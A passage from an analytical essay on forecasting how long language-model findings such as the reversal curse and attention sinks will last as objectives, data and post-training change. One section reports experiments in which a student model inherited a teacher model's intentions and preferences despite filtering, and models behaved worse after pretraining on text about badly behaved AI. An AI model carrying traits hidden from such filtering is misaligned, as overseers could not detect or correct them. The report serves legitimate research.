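*Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* proposes sorting objectives by how much they test, which makes sense if untested distinctions are free to vary. A predictor receives a grade for every output as soon as it produces it. On a 1,000-token passage, next-token prediction grades about 1,000 predictions and masked diffusion about 500 on average. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer gives one score for the whole passage, which leaves the model much freer in how it reaches that answer.

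A companion post, *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, explains why that freedom matters. In a game that gives a reward only after thousands of moves, a successful player must learn long chains of steps that have no value in themselves. A predictor graded immediately has no such incentive. Reinforcement learning with a reward for each token could, at least in principle, train an equivalent predictor, though less efficiently, so the difference doesn't depend on the label "reinforcement learning". It doesn't depend on left-to-right order either, because if developers had a model write a long passage and a critic score the whole, early tokens would become partly a means to later ones. The proposal therefore describes a spectrum, with ordinary predictors near one end and sparse-reward reinforcement learning near the other.

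This scheme puts next-token prediction and masked diffusion in the same class. It predicts that a lack of long-range goal-seeking will persist in any pure predictor and may disappear as sparse-reward training grows, though the post presents this as an expectation that needs testing. A commenter objected that a good enough predictor could imitate a committee of clever people planning at high speed, which would be dangerous however dense its training feedback was. Another pointed to GFlowNets, a method that typically scores complete sequences but, in the commenter's view, produces the same kind of predictor.

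The scheme is too coarse for the three findings because it puts them all in one class, even though the reversal curse differs sharply between two members of that class. It also does not explain why sinks form. It is useful for questions about goals and planning, and for finished chatbots, where it separates two stages of training that the phrase "the objective" conflates.

### A record of replacements

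All of these schemes assign a finding to a category. An alternative is to record what happened to the finding each time researchers replaced an ingredient. The finding survives if it still appears afterwards and fails if it disappears or becomes much weaker. This record is based on the experiments in the earlier sections. It is not an established standard, and other people might fill in some entries differently. An entry of "not isolated" means that none of those experiments changed the ingredient by itself.

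| Ingredient replaced | In-context learning | Reversal curse | Attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Not isolated | Failed with varying masking rates, though attention usually changed too | Survived in BERT and masked diffusion models |
| Data | Survived with DNA, proteins and program outputs; failed without bursts and in a chess model | Survived with ordinary one-order text; failed with reversed copies | Survived with images and random numbers |
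| Architecture | Survived in some recurrent networks and in Evo 2 | Survived changes of position encoding and depth in left-to-right models | Failed with Softpick and sigmoid attention; survived changes of position encoding |
| Tokenizer | Not isolated | Not isolated | Not isolated |
| Model size | Survived from 1 to 40 billion parameters in Evo 2 | Survived across the sizes of GPT-3 tested | Survived, even in small models |

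The forecast from such a record depends on what is changed. Attention sinks should survive a switch to masked diffusion, because they have before, but not a switch to Softpick. The record has no direct evidence about how a new tokenizer would affect any of the three. Knowing this is useful, because someone relying on the older labels would have guessed.

To be useful, each entry needs to record whether anything else changed at the same time, how large the change was and how the researchers defined the finding. The definition can affect the conclusion. By Zuhri's threshold, attention sinks did not survive the change to gated attention, but the tests in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* suggest that they did.

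A long list of cases where a finding survived a change can also mislead. Ten models that all use Llama's attention layer provide little more than one test of that layer. The list also contains no explanation, so it can't show how similar a new ingredient must be to an old one to give the same result. Jeon's equations partly fill this gap for the reversal curse, because they show what has to change.

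## Forecasting which findings will last

The record of replacements shows which changes should make a finding stop holding. How long the finding will last also depends on how likely developers are to make those changes and whether anything else could sustain the behaviour.

### From an attribution to a probability

The forecast takes three steps:

1. List the ingredients the finding needs, using experiments that replaced them.
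2. Estimate the chance that each ingredient will still be in use on the date that matters.
3. Ask what else could produce the same behaviour if an ingredient goes.

Suppose a company wants to know whether the models it buys in three years will still show the reversal curse. The failure needs next-token prediction and text that gives facts in only one order. Say next-token prediction has a 0.9 chance of remaining standard for three years, and there is a 0.5 chance that developers won't start adding reversed facts to their data. If the two are independent, the chance that both ingredients survive is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. (The figures are invented.)

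The reversal curse could also persist after one of its usual causes is gone. Jeon's masked models with learned absolute positions mostly failed on reversed facts, although they had a different objective. If the curse has a 0.2 chance of persisting for some such reason after either cause goes, that adds 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 to the 0.45 from multiplying the two chances. The forecast rises to 0.56, so on these figures the curse is slightly more likely to stay than to disappear.

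The 0.9 estimate also needs support. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude starting point: after n years without a change, the chance of k more is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). Next-token prediction has been the default for six years, since GPT-3 in 2020, so the chance of another three is 7/10. Raising that to 0.9 requires a reason beyond the track record, such as the cost of the alternatives.

### Why independence is doubtful

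Developers often redesign several parts at once. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, introduced a new attention mechanism and a new optimiser in the same release, so if a finding depended on the old versions, both would have been replaced at once. Other parts are tied together by design, such as next-token prediction and the causal mask.

Whether the ingredients survive independently hardly matters in the two-ingredient example. With chances of 0.9 and 0.5, the chance that both survive is between 0.4 and 0.5, however strongly they depend on each other. Dependence matters more for longer lists. Five ingredients with a 0.9 chance each have a joint chance of 0.59 if they are independent, 0.9 if they all survive or vanish together, and 0.5 if no two ever vanish together. Redesigns tend to change several ingredients at once, so multiplying the chances probably makes findings look less likely to last than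 they are.

Small errors in the individual estimates also compound. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) use similar arithmetic to illustrate how much capability a study might miss by testing an old model without tools or reasoning. Nine factors of 0.95 leave 63% of the capability, and nine factors of 0.90 leave 39%. Their own illustrative factors multiply to about 12%, but they warn that the factors interact and can compensate for one another. Four of the factors also mix a change of setting with a change of model, so the product may count some of the loss twice.

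### How fast the ingredients are changing

Modern language models are still "by and large" autoregressive, meaning that they are trained to predict the next token, according to Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026). But the history he gives of rival methods is a reason to avoid confident forecasts. Continuous diffusion represents tokens as lists of numbers, adds random noise to them and trains a network to remove it. Many groups tried it on text in 2022, but after 2023 virtually all new research had switched to discrete methods such as masking. By August 2026 the continuous approach was coming back. Dieleman speculates that one reason for the slump may have been a 2023 estimate that a continuous model was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one.

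Masked diffusion needs less compute than it used to, but Wang and colleagues found that it still trailed autoregressive training at a compute budget three times larger than any they had used to fit their curves. The main attraction of masked diffusion is speed. They cite open diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models of similar accuracy, and commercial ones reported to be up to ten times as fast.

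Developers can also switch a model's objective without training it from scratch. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes converting a 25-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to diffusion with less than 10% of the original model's training tokens. The converted model refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel, produces about 1,500 tokens a second on a single chip, and can still write left to right with only a small loss of quality. Because conversion takes so little training, 0.9 looks a little high for any one product. Conversion also complicates the question, because a converted model acquired most of its knowledge under the old objective. Dream, another converted model, answered half of the reversed questions in Jeon's tests, so for newly taught facts the current objective may matter more than the original one.

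Multi-token prediction is a milder change. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines a version in which an extra module predicts the token two places ahead by combining the network's representation of the current token with the actual next token. Every prediction still uses only earlier text, so most findings that depend on next-token prediction should hold under it too. The most likely exceptions concern planning, since DeepSeek suggests that the extra loss may lead the model to prepare its representations for later tokens.

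Reinforcement learning has grown faster than any new pretraining objective. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 fits that account. A Japanese summary of his article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), describes a similar case at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal pretraining losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. Kaplan still recommends using loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, which is a narrower task than forecasting the strength of the finished product.

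The evidence on reinforcement learning's share of computing is weaker. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, February 2026) reports that Scale AI, which helps several large developers train their models, now works mostly on reinforcement learning, though this describes only one supplier's business. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) says that Cursor used more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. It concludes that the same is now true at the frontier laboratories, but one coding model is weak evidence for that. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays Anthropic's statement that most of its recent models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning, but does not show how many of those operations went to reinforcement learning.

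The share could also rise or fall. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems and can scale pretraining again, but Kaplan warns that a shared limit on pretraining loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks loss is a good candidate for one shared measure of progress, so such a limit is at least under discussion.

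Attention mechanisms change much more often than the transformer's overall design. DeepSeek-V4 combines two kinds of compressed attention, and most layers in the Qwen3.5 model described earlier use linear attention. Findings that depend only on a transformer with some attention are therefore much more likely to last than those that require ordinary softmax attention in every layer, which are already out of date for some leading open models.

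Tokenizers seem likely to last, mostly out of habit. Byte-level models read the raw bytes of a text, which would expose the letters that tokens hide. Researchers have built such models for years, yet DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.5 and DiffusionGemma still use tokens. Spelling failures caused by the tokenizer could therefore easily last three more years in models that answer without reasoning or tools.

Data changes constantly, and the changes matter. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a representative public dataset and a representative model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of dataset and recipe. Since loss is hard to compare across datasets, they scored the models on ten benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes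 cut it by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because large models have spare capacity.

They also found that separate effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variance in scores, so interactions were small on this measure. But a forecast needs the ingredients to change independently, and two changes with separate effects on a benchmark can still arrive in the same release.

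The least visible change is the growing amount of AI-written text. Patel and Han did not test the effects of synthetic data, though they say the laboratories obviously use it widely. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of it goes into a leading model.

### When later training overrides the objective

A finding can fade although every ingredient it needed is still in place. Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, but reinforcement learning has a different target. In a common form, it maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The best probability for each answer is then proportional to

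pretrained probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Take the corpus in which "cat" follows "the" 70% of the time and "dog" 30%. If "dog" earns a reward of 1, "cat" earns nothing and β is 0.5, the two products are 2.22 and 0.70, so the probability of "dog" rises to 76%. The finished model no longer matches its corpus, although nobody changed the pretraining.

The same formula shows why other effects of pretraining survive. If an answer has a probability of one in a million, the same reward raises it only to about seven in a million. The model will almost never produce that answer, so it has little chance to learn from it. On the original cipher tests, o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but it still favoured probable answers.

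The reversal curse could fade in a similar way. When asked for a woman's famous son, a model trained to reason might list some likely actors and recall each one's mother, which needs only the forward fact. If there is a 0.25 chance that such training hides the failure while both ingredients remain, the 0.45 in the example falls to 0.34. Adding back the 0.11 for other causes gives 0.45 again. The two corrections cancel here only by coincidence, and the correction for later training would be much larger for a finding that is easy to train away.

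### When old behaviour gets copied

Findings that come from one recipe can also outlast it. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument about the specifications companies publish for how their models should behave. Companies present these documents as provisional, and OpenAI aims its own at models up to three months ahead, but Forethought expects them to have a large influence on much later models.

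One direct route is for a company to run its current model on problems with checkable answers and add the successful answers and reasoning to the next model's training data. Choosing text because it solves problems may not keep out the old model's attitudes. Forethought cites experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. In others, a teacher's fondness for something passed to the student even though a filtering model had been told exactly what to look for. The persona selection model would predict such transfer, because text from an old model shows the new one what kind of character to be.

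People also write about chatbots online, and later models are trained on that text. In experiments, models behaved worse after pretraining on discussions of badly behaved AI. Post-training removed most of that effect, but not all of it. Text that names "Claude" or "ChatGPT" might have a larger effect, though post-training could reduce that too.

Other routes run through people and institutions:

- A specification takes many teams to agree on, and billions of conversations have exposed its worst problems, so a company has good reasons to make only small changes.
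- Users get attached to a model's manner, which made it hard for OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o. Outside developers also build software that assumes a model will refuse certain requests.
- Once the public expects chatbots to be impartial about their makers and about politicians, a company that drops this behaviour will face protests.

Forethought doesn't measure how much any commercial model inherited from its predecessor, and admits that the size of the direct effect is hard to judge. It expects developers to overcome the effect fairly easily for narrow, noticeable behaviours, because they can write training examples to counter them. It expects broad attitudes and goals to be harder to change. The habits of users and developers protect only existing uses, so they do little to constrain what models do in new kinds of work.

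If the argument is right, the cause of a finding can change over time. Suppose one company's fine-tuning in 2024 gave its model a distinctive way of refusing requests. The company replaces that fine-tuning in 2025, but by then the same style of refusal appears in the synthetic data, in the specification and widely on the web. A forecaster who had attributed the finding to the fine-tuning recipe would expect it to disappear. An updated list of causes would include the data and the specification, either of which might be enough to sustain it.

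### Whether convergence extends to reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence that separate training runs end up alike comes from pretraining, much of it from small models. There is a good argument that reinforcement learning will be less consistent, because the model learns from answers it has written itself, whereas the text in pretraining is the same whatever the model predicts. If two methods solve a problem equally well, a run that happens to succeed with one of them early will use it more often, earn more reward with it, and may never explore the other. Another run with the same data and settings could settle on the other method. Agreement between pretrained models would therefore reveal less about finished models as reinforcement learning takes up more of training.

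A defender of convergence can reply that reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model, and that the penalty described above discourages moving far from it. Models that were similar at the start should therefore stay largely similar. When an automatic checker accepts only correct answers, successful runs must also produce the same answers, even if they reach them differently.

The reply is more convincing for abilities than for habits. Many differences in tone or personality don't affect the reward, so the reward doesn't make runs converge on the same ones. Hubinger also pointed out in 2022 that not every run succeeds. For now it seems reasonable to expect an ability with a checkable reward to appear in several companies' models, and to test a habit separately in each model. A better answer would require several large reinforcement learning runs that start from the same base model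 and differ only in their random seeds.

### Why four families can amount to one test

If four model families share a training corpus, a finding that appears in all of them has been tested on only one set of data. This matters because forecasters naturally trust a finding more when it appears in several families.

Suppose a finding is equally likely to be general or to come from some peculiarity of one corpus. Four model families trained on that corpus all show it. This result was certain under either explanation, so the odds are still even. Then a single model trained on an unrelated corpus shows it too. If the same peculiarity would turn up in an unrelated corpus one time in five, the chance that the finding is general rises to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%. The single model is therefore better evidence about whether the finding depends on the corpus than all four families are. The four families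 may still be a good test of whether it depends on architecture, if their architectures really differ.

A large number of models can hide this problem. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models in ten variants, all on the SlimPajama dataset with the same tokenizer. Their estimates of the extra compute diffusion needs are well tested across sizes and designs, but they might differ on code or another language. Even corpora with different names often draw on the same web crawls. Patel and Han's grid is a better example of how to test the effect of data, because they combined the same recipes with different corpora, although they too relied heavily on web text.

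### How published evidence ages

Published findings about language models usually describe old models. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compared or benchmarked language models, many of them in medicine. At publication, the newest model in each had been out for a median of 474 days. The annual median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. But newer models arrived faster, and the share of papers published after the release of a successor to their newest model rose from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026.

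Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. Where journals gave submission dates, the newest model used was already a median of 299 days old at submission, and the journal took another 137 days. Of the articles published after a successor's release, 81% were also submitted after it. Preprints used younger models, with a median age of 218 days.

This delay takes up part of any forecast period. If an ingredient has a 0.5 chance of lasting three years from a model's release, and the risk is constant, it has about a 0.74 chance of lasting the 474 days until a typical paper comes out.

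Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far tested models lagged in capability rather than in days. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. For the papers they could score, the median gap between the tested model and the best one available at the time was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index. That is about 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap is growing by about 4 points a year. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test, so a reader often can't tell which recipe the result applies to.

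Researchers also seem to be abandoning models sooner. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 models as research tools. With each later release year, the time to peak use fell by 27% and the period of heavy use by 23%. These figures may overstate the trend because the study had to leave out models whose use was still rising, so it could include only those recent models that peaked early. Trišović reports that the result holds under different minimum model ages, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

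None of these studies repeated the old experiments, so they show how old the evidence is, not how much of it has become false. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, looked at a smaller set of 40 studies, chosen for variety, and asked which kinds of claim depend most on a current model. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old, and only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor. Iacono's classification is a proposal and has no measured rates behind it, but it fits the findings in the earlier sections:

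| Kind of claim | Example | How quickly it may date |
|---|---|---|
| Score or ranking | GPT-4 decodes 13% of improbable sentences | Quickly, often with the next major release |
| Behaviour of a product | How often a chatbot refuses a request | Quickly, and sometimes without a new model, because tools and settings change |
| Error pattern or mechanism | Wrong answers lean towards common text | Varies; the pattern can outlast the score |
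| Effect on people or institutions | How far students trust a chatbot | Often more slowly |

The cipher experiments measured both how well models scored and what pattern their errors followed. o1 scored higher than the earlier models, but its errors still followed that pattern. When researchers attribute a behavior to the pretraining objective, they are usually making a claim about its mechanism, so a higher score from a new model doesn't refute the claim.

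Iacono recommends choosing a small set of revealing cases in advance and rerunning them after a major release or a change of tools. For the reversal curse, a few dozen invented facts, each stated in one order, would be enough to detect a large change. The best time to rerun the cases is when a developer announces a new objective or a new way of preparing its data, because the forecast depends on both.
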